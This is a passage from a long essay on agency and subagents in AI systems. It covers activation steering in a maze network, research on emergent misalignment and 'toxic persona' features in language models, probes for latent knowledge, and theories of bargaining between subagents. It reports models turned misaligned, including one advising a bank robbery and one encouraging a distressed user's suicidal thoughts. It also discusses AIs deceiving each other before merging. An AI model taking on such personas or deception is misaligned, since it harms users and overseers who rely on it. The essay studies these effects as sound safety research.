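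Mini and colleagues then examined the network's activations, which about halfway through the network form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In eleven of these channels, the high numbers tracked the cheese's location in the maze. The researchers replaced the activations in those eleven channels with activations from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

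Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value also often drew the mouse to the matching spot in the maze, though some spots were much harder to steer it to than others. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all eleven channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

### Whether the mouse had subagents

The researchers clearly found something, but it may not have been a goal. One reader asked why they treated channel 55, the one they edited most, as part of the mouse's motivation rather than its belief about where the cheese was. A defender answered that changing where the mouse thinks the cheese is also changes what it seeks. The defender added that any motivation, broken down far enough, consists of parts that are not motivations. That is true, but it makes channel 55 like the map in the taxi office, which helps the drivers reach a destination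 but has no goal of its own.

Another experiment supports the reader's view. Mini and colleagues recorded a network's activations in a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the "cheese vector". They similarly made a "top-right vector" by comparing activations in a maze with those in a version whose path reached further up. Then they added these vectors to the network's activations or subtracted them.

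| Change | Effect at the fork |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | The mouse is much less likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect |
| Add the top-right vector | The mouse is more likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | The mouse is no less likely to head for the corner |

Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse keener on the cheese, though it should have if the vector measured how much the mouse wanted cheese. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese, while adding it does nothing because the mouse can already see the cheese. This would explain why a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place. Grietzer's suggestion can't be the whole explanation, because the mouse did not always behave as if the cheese were missing.

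The two goals competed at the fork, but nothing suggests that they bargained. When the researchers added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector together, they got both effects at once, as expected if the influences simply add up. Two bargainers could have agreed to visit the corner first and fetch the cheese afterwards, since reaching the cheese ended an attempt. But this network was a poor place to look for bargaining, because it had no memory and so could not keep track of whether it had already been to the corner.

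The comparison with a single agent is also inconclusive. A formula that used only the number of steps from the fork to the cheese was right 75.4% of the time, and the formula with three distances did better. But the three-distance formula adds the distances into one score and predicts a choice from that score, which is also how one would model a single agent with slightly unusual preferences. The result is evidence against the mouse caring only about reaching the cheese in as few steps as possible, but not against it having a single, more complicated goal.

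### What the theory contributed

Shard theory made a successful prediction. Before the project began, Turner proposed checking whether straight-line distance would matter, although on the usual view of such agents only the number of steps should matter. He also said he would not have tried the project without the theory, though he had not carefully worked out how much credit it deserved.

Other people made similar predictions without it. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, posted before the results, Turner invited readers to predict them. One reader expected straight-line distance to matter more than distance through the maze, and thought several goals more likely than one. This reader warned that a conversation with the team might have given something away, but argued mainly from the type of network, which processes an image in small patches and so might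 easily learn to go to nearby cheese. Another reader put the probability of a single objective at 0.5%.

The theory also misled the researchers. In their first account of the results, an online post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, they say they had expected the mouse to choose the cheese more often when the fork was close to the top-right corner, where the mouse had earned its rewards. After allowing for the other distances, they found the opposite and said they were confused. They had also expected the mouse to have one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, so at first they dismissed mazes where it did something else as exceptions. They later decided that its goals were richer than those two.

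One reader predicted that shards would describe AI less accurately as it improved, and that by human-level ability or earlier, it would be more accurate to describe an AI as choosing actions for their consequences. Ngo expects the opposite, at least until AI far exceeds human ability.

The most useful product of the maze project was probably the technique of steering a network with vectors. In January 2023, after the cheese vector worked on a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% chance that people could change important properties of a language model in the same way, without retraining it. He lowered his estimate to 35% when several other vectors failed in the maze, then raised it to 65% after further results. That May, he and his colleagues steered GPT-2-XL, an early language model, by adding vectors such as the difference between its activations for "Love" and "Hate". Others had already used vectors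 to change the style of a model's sentences, so the technique did not depend on shard theory, but Turner's group did a lot to develop it.

This technique, now called activation steering, works whether or not a network has subagents. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside one of its Claude models, and the model began mentioning the bridge in answer to almost anything. That didn't show that part of the model already had the goal of talking about the bridge. An experimenter who finds a direction that changes behaviour still has to determine whether it belongs to anything with a goal.

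### Villains in language models

The best candidates for subagents in language models are personas, the characters that a model can play. Interest in them grew after Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after they trained it on code with hidden security flaws. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, reports the same effect from training on bad advice. GPT-4o trained on incorrect answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

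To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, which broke the network's activations down into 2.1 million simpler features, each of which is a direction. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity looked most interesting after the bad training, strengthened each one in the original model, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment.

They called the strongest of these the "toxic persona" feature, because in ordinary text it responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The feature also gave an early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment tests.

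Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters, including villains, from the text it first trains on. A villain is more likely than an honest adviser to give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice strengthens the villain character, including its other habits.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model assigns a 99% chance that the author of its answers is a careful adviser, who gives bad advice 1% of the time, and a 1% chance that the author is a villain, who gives bad advice 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one piece of bad advice raises the chance of a villain to about 48%, and a second raises it to about 99%. Real training adjusts weights and does not apply Bayes' rule directly, but the calculation explains why narrow evidence can have broad effects. It doesn't require subagents, because the villain and the adviser are hypotheses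 about who is writing, and their probabilities can change without either of them acting.

Some of the results look more like a coalition. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature could. Different kinds of bad training also activated different mixtures of features, and no single feature reproduced the behaviour of any misaligned model. One could describe these models as coalitions with different weights. But Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the features interact, so we can't tell whether the features compete, bargain or simply have effects that add up.

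The features seem to come from stories. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. By strengthening a single feature, they could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

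### A map of characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary characters as well as villains. They had three language models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each model's activations over its answers in each role. Between 4 and 19 directions in activation space, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The main direction was much the same in all three models, running from fantastical characters such as bards to helpful ones such as reviewers. The model's usual Assistant persona was near the helpful end.

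Lu and colleagues could repeat the analysis on one model as it was before its developers trained it to be an assistant. The directions were nearly identical in both versions, so the model had probably learned them from ordinary text.

A model's position on this map can predict harmful behavior. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant persona while talking to a simulated user in emotional distress, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues prevented this by limiting how far the model's activations could move along the main direction.

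A map like this is already useful in the way Ngo hopes his maps of subagents will be. But it locates roles, and Lu and colleagues averaged over answers in which the model played one role at a time, so they could not have detected two characters competing within a single answer. In ordinary conversations, the map's directions accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Most of the rest probably reflects the model's topic and phrasing.

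### A role or something more

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) distinguishes claims about a persona's representation from claims about its disposition. The first kind is that some direction predicts a behaviour and that changing the direction changes the behaviour, while the second is that the model carries something into situations it wasn't trained for. The steering experiments mainly support claims about representation. A subagent also needs a disposition, because a goal that disappears when the topic changes explains very little.

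Emergent misalignment carries over to new topics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a study by Su and colleagues that compared training on a bad character's answers with training on answers that were merely wrong. The character's answers caused misalignment that was stronger and spread further, while the model stayed as capable as before. This is evidence that the model learns something about a character and not just a habit of making mistakes.

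Emergent misalignment may also be more than acting. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports measurements of what models internally treat as true. Models trained to play a character gave fluent answers in that role, but these measurements barely changed. Emergent misalignment changed them broadly, well beyond the subject of the harmful training. If the villain were a subagent with its own beliefs, though, one might expect to find them alongside the model's old ones. A broad change in what the model treats as true looks more like a change to the whole model, although a method designed to detect only one set of beliefs could easily miss a second.

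Other researchers doubt that personas are the right explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct, instead of just moving it from a good character to a bad one. It proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving the way it answers questionnaires in character. If the Assistant still turned bad, damage to the other characters could not be the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should stop treating models like people and explain the effect by how the training examples generalise, partly by measuring how similar the model's representations of those examples are.

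Anthropic has a more general account, the persona selection model, in which early training teaches a model many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On one view of what lies behind the Assistant, the network is an alien creature that has its own aims and plays the Assistant, while on another it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulated person and has no aims itself. Neither view involves a coalition, since the first has one agent playing another and the second has a single simulated agent. Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how its assistants behave, but less sure that it is a complete explanation. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the account also doesn't predict how coherent a persona will be after further training.

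Describing a network as a single agent can also explain quite a lot. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats a language model moving around a grid as a single agent with a goal. The researchers could decode information about its distance from the goal and its next several moves from its activations. Objects that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task affected the model. A shard theorist might have expected this, but a single agent can also be distracted.

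Theorists of subagents do not seem to have predicted emergent misalignment. Experts surveyed before Betley and colleagues published the result found it highly unexpected. The informal account of the Waluigi effect is older, but it concerns training towards good behaviour, while Betley and colleagues trained their model on bad behaviour. Lee, Kondor and Ngo published their theorems after the result was known. The evidence best fits the idea that language models simulate characters, which people were already discussing in 2022 without needing a theory of how those characters bargain.

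### The search for beliefs

Ngo's model for searching a network is the method in Burns and colleagues' *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). For each question, a simple probe reads p and q, the probabilities of a statement answering yes and one answering no, and tries to minimise

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from outputting 50% for everything, because it equals 0.25 in that case and only 0.0001 when the outputs are 99% and 1%.

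But many properties besides truth fit this pattern. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) includes a proof that any yes-or-no property of the questions fits it perfectly. For example, suppose a probe sets p to 1 and q to 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and sets p to 0 and q to 1 otherwise. The formula gives zero for every question, although the probe detects only whether the number of letters is even.

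A simple probe might not be able to compute that property, but experiments showed that the problem was real. When the researchers added a character's opinion to each question, the search could find that opinion instead of the right answer. Random words at the end of the questions could also lead the search to a wrong result.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains why. Before searching, Burns and colleagues remove the most prominent difference between the two statements, which is that one contains "yes" and the other "no". They then assume that the next most prominent difference is the model's knowledge, but it may be something else. The 2024 paper offers a way to remove more of these irrelevant differences, but the method still can't separate what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know.

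This problem would be harder to solve in Ngo's search, since even an exact equation did not single out beliefs. If a theory of subagents predicts only that some parts of a network combine by logarithmic pooling, a search will probably find many sets of parts that fit.

Examples with known answers would help test Ngo's search for subagents. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Probes trained on labelled examples could usually recover the right answer from the models' middle layers, even when the models gave the wrong one. People can label factual questions because they know the answers, but nobody has a list of the subagents in a real language model. Someone could instead train a small network to have two known goals and check whether Ngo's search finds them. The search would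 also have to find no subagents in a network trained to have only one goal.

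## How to judge conceptual progress before there is a method

A test like this needs a theory definite enough to search with, and most research on agency has not reached that stage. Soares admitted in 2018 that, until it does, people have to judge progress mostly by abstract argument. Before then, funders have to decide whether to support the work, and researchers have to decide whether another year on the same idea is worth it.

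### Asking experts

The most thorough attempt to judge such work from outside began in 2016, when Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best results of the previous eighteen months. MIRI sent five. One was about computer systems that reason about computations like their own, and the rest were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that are too laborious to check. MIRI had written up four of the results, and outside academics and two technical advisers read each one. The advisers came from a group of four that included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. The fifth result, logical induction, existed only as a presentation, which Christiano and Daniel Dewey attended.

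Open Philanthropy wanted to know how relevant the research was to reducing risk from AI and how much progress MIRI had made. The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Most reviewers found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one thought few computer scientists could have written the paper on self-reference. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

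Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date. Most of the reasons for giving anything had little to do with the papers. For example, few other people were working on the problem, and MIRI had drawn attention to it early.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, a funder learns little from an unfavourable review. Suppose the progress has a 50% chance of being real, and a reviewer would be unimpressed 80% of the time if it is real and 95% of the time if it isn't. An unfavourable review then lowers the chance that the progress is real to 46%, but an enthusiastic one raises it to 80%.

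Something like this happened a year later. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. Most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much more robust case that the work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

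One enthusiastic reviewer is weaker evidence if the funder asked many people. With the same invented figures, at least one of ten independent reviewers would be enthusiastic about empty work 40% of the time. The review also mainly settled a doubt about the technical quality of MIRI's work. Experts can recognise good mathematics fairly reliably, but they have no special training in judging whether it will make anyone less confused about AI.

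### What philosophers of science look for

Larry Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), treated science as problem-solving and separated empirical problems from conceptual ones. An empirical problem is something in the world that needs explaining. A conceptual problem is a defect in a theory, such as an ambiguity or a conflict with another well-founded belief. For example, Newton's theory of gravity predicted the motions of the planets, but his critics could not see how the Sun could pull on the Earth through empty space. On Laudan's view, removing such a problem is progress even if the new theory predicts nothing more than the old one. But he also counted the problems a new theory creates, so a researcher who solves one conceptual problem and creates two others may have made the theory worse overall.

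Imre Lakatos was more demanding. He judged a series of theories, and called it progressive if each version predicted facts that nobody expected and some of the predictions came true. He called it degenerating if theorists only adjusted their theory to fit facts they already knew. His colleague Elie Zahar argued that a known fact can also count if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. For example, astronomers had known for over fifty years that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's laws predict. Einstein then derived the right amount from general relativity without adding anything to the theory for that purpose.

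Finnur Dellsén proposed in 2016 that a science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world, even if they don't yet have good evidence that they are right. In 1905 Einstein explained how collisions with molecules would make tiny specks in water jitter, although he was not sure that this was the motion botanists had seen. By Dellsén's standard, he had made progress before any experiment confirmed his explanation. His standard suits deconfusion well, but it is much easier to apply in hindsight, because the explanation has to be correct.

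Rudolf Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing a vague concept with an exact one. His example was "fish", which used to cover whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that departs from ordinary usage but supports many more generalisations. *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015) compares Carnap's method with the view that formal languages are tools for thinking. Anyone who defines "agent" or "subagent" mathematically faces the paradox in the title. As the definition moves further from the vague idea, it can add more, but it becomes less certain that the theorems are about agents.

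### Tests from within the field

Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) describes a game that researchers can play alone or together. Builder argues that some plan would keep a powerful AI safe, using assumptions that are as few and as plausible as possible. Breaker looks for a case that makes an assumption doubtful, or one in which all the assumptions hold and the plan still fails. Words that repeatedly stall the game, such as "optimization" or "values", are the ones to clarify. Researchers can then judge a new definition by whether the next round gets further.

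Demski gives quantilisers as an example of work done the right way. A quantiliser ranks a pool of ordinary plans, such as those a person might propose, and picks one at random from the top 1% rather than choosing the plan with the highest score. If one plan in a million from the whole pool would be disastrous, then at most one in ten thousand from the top 1% would be. This holds whatever "disastrous" means, so Builder doesn't have to define that word.

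A critic objected that the game can make researchers treat every imagined danger as real, until they are considering only a small, contorted set of solutions. An experiment might show that one of the simple plans they abandoned works. Demski replied that Builder can argue that a danger is improbable, and that players should return to abandoned plans when they get stuck elsewhere. Neither point rules out running the experiment. But players can only compare arguments, so a definition could help Builder make a lot of progress in the game without being true of any real system.

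Adam Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021) warns against rushing to define an idea mathematically and then studying the definition instead of the idea. Shimi, who trained in theoretical computer science, admits doing this with "goal-directedness". He also warns against judging such work by its elegance, generality or mathematical difficulty, because most successful definitions in the field use simple mathematics. One commenter advises working out a concept separately for at least three uses, as different as possible, before trying to unify them.

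When Alex Altair of Dovetail published his research agenda, a reader asked about his feedback loops and worried about how to tell whether the work was making real progress. Another reader feared that pressure for quick, legible results would push people towards whatever is easy to see. Einstein, for example, was puzzled by light at sixteen and needed about ten years to turn the puzzle into a theory. The first reader answered that the field must try for faster feedback. Einstein is also a selective example, since people rarely write about those who spent ten years on a hunch that came to nothing.

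Altair keeps a list of examples that any new definition has to handle correctly, which gives him feedback within an afternoon. Such a list should include things that are not agents. Another reader of his agenda pointed out that even a rock is an optimiser in a broad enough sense, and a definition that includes rocks cannot help anyone recognise a dangerous AI.

These proposals overlap enough to reduce them to five questions, each of which weak work can seem to pass.

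| Question | Closest source | How weak work can seem to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Can people use the concept without its author? | Soares, who says that people can pass clear concepts on | They repeat its vocabulary but draw no new conclusions |
| Does it unify things, or only rename them? | Dellsén and Carnap | It gives an old rule a new name |
| Does it survive the best objection? | Demski | Its defenders change the definition after each objection |
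| Does it solve a puzzle that somebody named beforehand? | Laudan | Its author restates the puzzle to suit the theory |
| Does it predict anything? | Lakatos | It predicts what everyone already expected |

### Whether other people can use the ideas

Geometric rationality does fairly well on the first question, though it took three years. A step-by-step restatement appeared in December 2025, written by someone who found the ideas intriguing but Garrabrant's original explanation hard to follow. It begins with a single maximiser, moves to bargaining between two of them, then builds up to teams and societies, and rederives Kelly betting, Thompson sampling and Bayes' rule along the way.

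The restatement also goes beyond what Garrabrant had written. He generally builds his groups out of ordinary maximisers, and the restatement's author wanted to know whether simpler parts would do. Suppose one part of a body values heat and scores a temperature of T degrees Fahrenheit as T, while another values cold and scores it as 197.2 − T. Multiplying the scores gives T(197.2 − T), which is greatest at 98.6 degrees, normal body temperature. Two parts that each always want more of something can act together like a thermostat. The construction fails above 197.2 degrees, where one score becomes negative, but that is far hotter than a human body can survive.

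This is good evidence that the concept can pass from one person to another, because someone other than Garrabrant used it to reach a new result and could see where the result fails. The restatement also ends with ten open questions, including what each party would get without a deal when there are more than two parties. If Alice, Bob and Carol cannot agree, Alice and Bob may still make a deal without Carol, so there is no single "no deal" outcome from which to measure everyone's gains.

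Coalitional agency is harder to pass on to others. Ngo's earlier post *Coalitional agency* describes the idea as "still fairly nascent" in his own mind. The idea assumes that subagents know something about the situation they are in, which he concedes is even more speculative than assuming this of whole AI systems. The critic who responded to his conference talk tried to state Ngo's position in a form he would accept, working partly from memory because the claims did not seem to be in writing. Ngo accepted one of the paraphrases as good and then refined it. An opponent can evidently grasp the outline, but Ngo co-authored the main mathematical development so far, the theorems about pooling.

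### One formula for several old rules

Garrabrant's best claim to have unified something rests on a short calculation. Suppose several parties share a fixed total S, and each cares only about the size of its own share. If party i has a fraction vᵢ of the power and receives aᵢ, the geometric rule maximises

v₁ ln a₁ + v₂ ln a₂ + … + vₙ ln aₙ

At the maximum, moving a little from one party to another makes no difference, so vᵢ/aᵢ is the same for everyone. Each party therefore receives aᵢ = vᵢS, a share equal to its power. Three well-known rules follow.

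| Rule | What the parties share | Parties and their power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly betting | $100 | The future self who sees heads, 60%, and the one who sees tails, 40% | $60 on heads and $40 on tails, or $20 on heads after the bets cancel |
| Thompson sampling | The probability of acting | Two slot machines, with 70% and 30% chances of being the better one | Play the first machine 70% of the time |
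| Bayes' rule | A total belief of 100% | Two surviving hypotheses, with earlier probabilities of 30% and 20% | 60% and 40% |

Bayes' rule needs one extra step. Evidence has ruled out a third hypothesis, which had a probability of 50%. Giving it a share of zero would make the whole product zero, so Garrabrant lets its share shrink towards zero and takes the limit.

Learning this calculation teaches one something about all three rules. But the formula just returns the shares of power one puts in. To use it for Thompson sampling, one must first calculate each machine's chance of being the better one, which is already the answer. The restatement's author also finds it odd that the parties care only about how much influence they get.

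The commenter's advice about separate uses also shows that Garrabrant has no finished definition of geometric rationality that covers all his examples, though they share a formula. He gives a formal definition when he argues against the independence axiom, but when a reader asked how Kelly betting fits it, he agreed that the definition was more about Nash bargaining.

Another critic complained that everything in the family already has a name, such as Nash bargaining or the proportional-fair rule. This critic wanted to call them mechanisms for group decisions rather than a kind of rationality, because readers might otherwise think somebody had refuted the standard theory. Garrabrant asked in reply why Bob can have preferences if a couple can't. If Bob's mind also consists of parts that disagree, the economics of groups applies to it too, and calling the mechanisms a kind of rationality would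 be more than a change of name. But whether minds have such parts is a factual question that we can't settle from the formula.

A reader made a similar complaint to Ngo, arguing that coalitions are unnecessary because a single agent could choose to listen to other agents and do what their coalition would want. Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need the concept of a company because people could make separate contracts with each other. A company's staff policy covers everyone at once, and people fight over what it should be, which is hard to see in a list of contracts. This is a good defence of coalitions as a useful unit of description. To complete the comparison, Ngo would have to show an event inside an agent that people can explain by its coalition but can't easily explain otherwise.

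### What it costs to drop independence

Decision theorists have objected most strongly to Garrabrant's rejection of the independence axiom. Some cite Harsanyi's theorem on weighted sums of utilities, but the theorem assumes that the group itself obeys independence, so it can't show that a group should. The economist Peter Diamond challenged that assumption in 1967 with the same coin toss that Garrabrant's rule favours. Garrabrant takes Diamond's side in this old dispute and extends that position to the parts of a single mind.

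One can measure exactly how far his rule departs from a weighted sum. If Alice's expected utility is A and Bob's is B, a small change raises the product AB when

(change in A)/A + (change in B)/B > 0

At the margin, the geometric rule is a weighted sum in which each person's weight is one divided by what they already expect. In the couple's choice between Atlanta and Boston, both expect 2 in Boston, so their weights are equal. Once Bob has an 80% chance of California, the best plan gives Alice an expected 2.2 and Bob 8.2, so each unit for Alice counts about 3.7 times as much as one for him. Atlanta, worth 3 to her and 1 to him, now scores 12.1, while Boston, worth 2 to each, scores 9.4. The axiom requires the couple to keep the same weights whatever else might happen, but under the geometric rule the weights change with what each person expects.

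Recalculating at the wrong moment can cost the couple money. Suppose the job falls through, and someone offers to let them switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they recalculate then, Boston again has the higher product, so they pay, even though they had foreseen that the job might fall through and had planned to go to Atlanta if it did.

The losses can be much larger than a penny. Suppose a coin toss will make either Alice or Bob lucky. They then choose between an outcome worth 4 to each of them and one worth 10 to the lucky person and 1 to the other. If they apply the geometric rule after the toss, they compare the products, 16 and 10, and take 4 each. If they had decided beforehand to favour whoever was lucky, each would have expected 5.5. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has made a related objection to ex-ante prioritarianism, the view that a group should give priority to people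 whose expectations are worse. Adding the logarithms of people's expected utilities is one version of that view.

Garrabrant answers that the couple should refuse to pay the penny and keep to their original plan, which was fair because Bob had a chance of California. But a critic asked what it means to say they prefer Boston to Atlanta if they turn down the chance to switch. From that point on, they choose exactly like an expected utility maximiser that gives Alice 3.7 times as much weight as Bob.

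More generally, if parties can toss coins and agree on the probabilities, any arrangement that can't be improved for one party without harming another also maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, for some choice of weights. A couple who make one plan for their whole future and keep to it therefore look much like an ordinary maximiser. The fairness is in how they chose the weights. This means the rule departs less from the standard theory than it first appears to, and is also harder to exploit.

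The couple still need to know when the original plan was made, even for events they never considered. For those events, Garrabrant would have them do what they would have agreed to in advance. But that depends on how far back they imagine making the agreement. If Bob's career took off by luck, they would give each other fairly equal weights if they reasoned from before it took off, but would favour Alice if they reasoned from afterwards.

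Another critic would say that the couple obeys the axiom if outcomes are described more finely. "Atlanta after Bob missed a job" could be a different outcome from "Atlanta", with a different utility. But if people may redescribe outcomes whenever a choice looks inconsistent, the axiom no longer forbids anything.

Some objections are about waste. If Bob would pay more to avoid Atlanta than Alice would need to accept Boston, both could gain if they went to Boston and he paid her. Garrabrant agrees, and says that parties who can freely transfer utility should maximise the sum and compensate each other afterwards. His example was meant to involve a decision too big for compensation to work.

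A critic of Ngo applied the general result to merging AIs, arguing that they should want an arrangement that cannot be improved for both. Every such arrangement maximises some weighted sum, so they should merge into an ordinary maximiser, though they might have to toss a coin to decide which one. Ngo answered that real agents can't arrange just any merger. The most efficient marriage might be one where one spouse decides everything and considers the other's wishes, but the other spouse would have little reason to trust that this would continue. Countries likewise accept the inefficiency of democracy because it makes power safer to share.

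Another reader suggested that two AIs could build a successor together, both check the successor's program, and give it everything they own. Ngo thinks this works only if the program states its goals explicitly, which a neural network does not. An AI could also gain by actually changing itself before the other side inspects it, for instance by becoming an AI that gets angry without cake. If he is right, the case for coalitions depends on how well agents can verify each other's goals. Better tools for reading neural networks would weaken that case, because agents that can see each other's goals have less need of a procedure that protects against lying.

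### The five-and-ten problem

Ngo named the five-and-ten problem in advance as something his theory should solve, which makes it a fair test. Demski and Garrabrant explain the general difficulty behind it using Emmy, an agent who lives inside her world. She will take only one action, and which one she takes is just another fact about that world, so it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the ones she doesn't take.

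In the standard version, an agent that knows its own program spends a long time looking for a proof that taking five dollars pays more than taking ten. It takes the five if it finds one and the ten otherwise. This procedure goes wrong. Let S be the statement "if I take the five, I get five, and if I take the ten, I get nothing".

1. If the agent finds a proof of S, it takes the five.
2. If it takes the five, it gets five, so the first half of S is true. The second half is then true as well, because its condition is false.
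3. So if the agent can prove S, then S is true, and the agent can work this out from its own program.

By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a system of this kind that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the five, without making a logical error or proving anything false.

Researchers have known for years that adding a rule partly repairs this: if the agent proves it will not take an option, it immediately takes that option. The first step then no longer follows, because the agent might take the ten under this rule. The repair works for simple agents that reason by proof, but it looks like a trick, and it doesn't explain what the agent should imagine when it considers the ten.

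Ngo has not published a solution, but his proposal that subagents bid for the right to act suggests one. He gives each option its own subagent. The subagent for the $10 can afford to bid up to $10, while the subagent for the $5 will bid at most $5, so the agent takes the $10.

However, the original problem can recur inside the auction. If both subagents reason by proof about the whole agent, the subagent for the ten may prove that winning would bring it nothing, and so bid nothing. The subagent for the five then wins, and what was proved is vacuously true, as before, because the subagent for the ten did not win. Avoiding this requires a subagent that is willing to bet against the proof and has money to lose.

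Ngo's auction, in which the winner receives the reward its plan earns, comes from work by Demski and others. Over many rounds, a subagent that had gambled on the ten would grow richer and win more often. But a subagent can't learn from experience if the choice arises only once. A reader also doubted Ngo's claim that rational subagents never bid more than they expect to receive, because a subagent might overbid for a while to mislead the others.

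The auction also gets its good result by trying the ten and seeing what happens, which a single learning agent can do by occasionally acting at random. So coalitional agency suggests a promising way to state the problem, but nothing yet shows that a solution requires subagents.

Geometric rationality does better on a different puzzle. Wei Dai, a programmer who has long written about decision theory, had earlier described two AIs that want to merge. One wants to turn 60% of the universe into paperclips, and the other wants to turn 60% of it into staples. Suppose that with their combined resources, a merged AI would have an 89% chance of achieving the first goal or a 90% chance of achieving the second. A merged AI that added their utilities would make staples, so the paperclip AI would refuse to join. Under the geometric rule, the merged AI would toss a fair coin, which gives the two goals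 chances of 44.5% and 45%, and both AIs may well prefer that to a war. One reader pointed out that the AIs could toss the coin first and then build an ordinary maximiser for the winner's goal. That also works, but the geometric rule, unlike the standard theory, gives the merged AI itself a reason to prefer the toss.

### What the ideas predict

Geometric rationality is mainly advice about how to choose, so people who ignore it do not refute it. By Zahar's standard, it gets no credit for Kelly betting or Thompson sampling, because Garrabrant started from them. If it is read as a description of real groups or minds, its most distinctive prediction is the couple's reversal. When one side gains a good chance of something it loves, the whole should start to favour the other side in unrelated choices, which an expected utility maximiser with fixed weights would never do.

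Ngo listed the Waluigi effect as a target before he and his co-authors wrote their theorem about it, so it is not a novel prediction of coalitional agency. Thornley's work on shutdown did better, because training models with DReST changed how they chose between gambles as his theory predicted.

Ngo has made one claim that could become a prediction. He suspects that agents merge more easily when their goals are simple and easy for others to read, whether or not the agents maximise expected utility. Companies that aim for profit often buy each other. Spain became one country partly through a royal marriage, which had to satisfy only two monarchs and not everyone they ruled. He expects that dictators would find it easier than democracies to bargain for a seat on a small council that controlled powerful AI. He chose these examples to illustrate an idea, and an economist who had never heard of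 subagents would also expect simple goals to make contracts easier to write. To meet Lakatos's standard for progress, Ngo would need a case where his theory and the economist's make different predictions.
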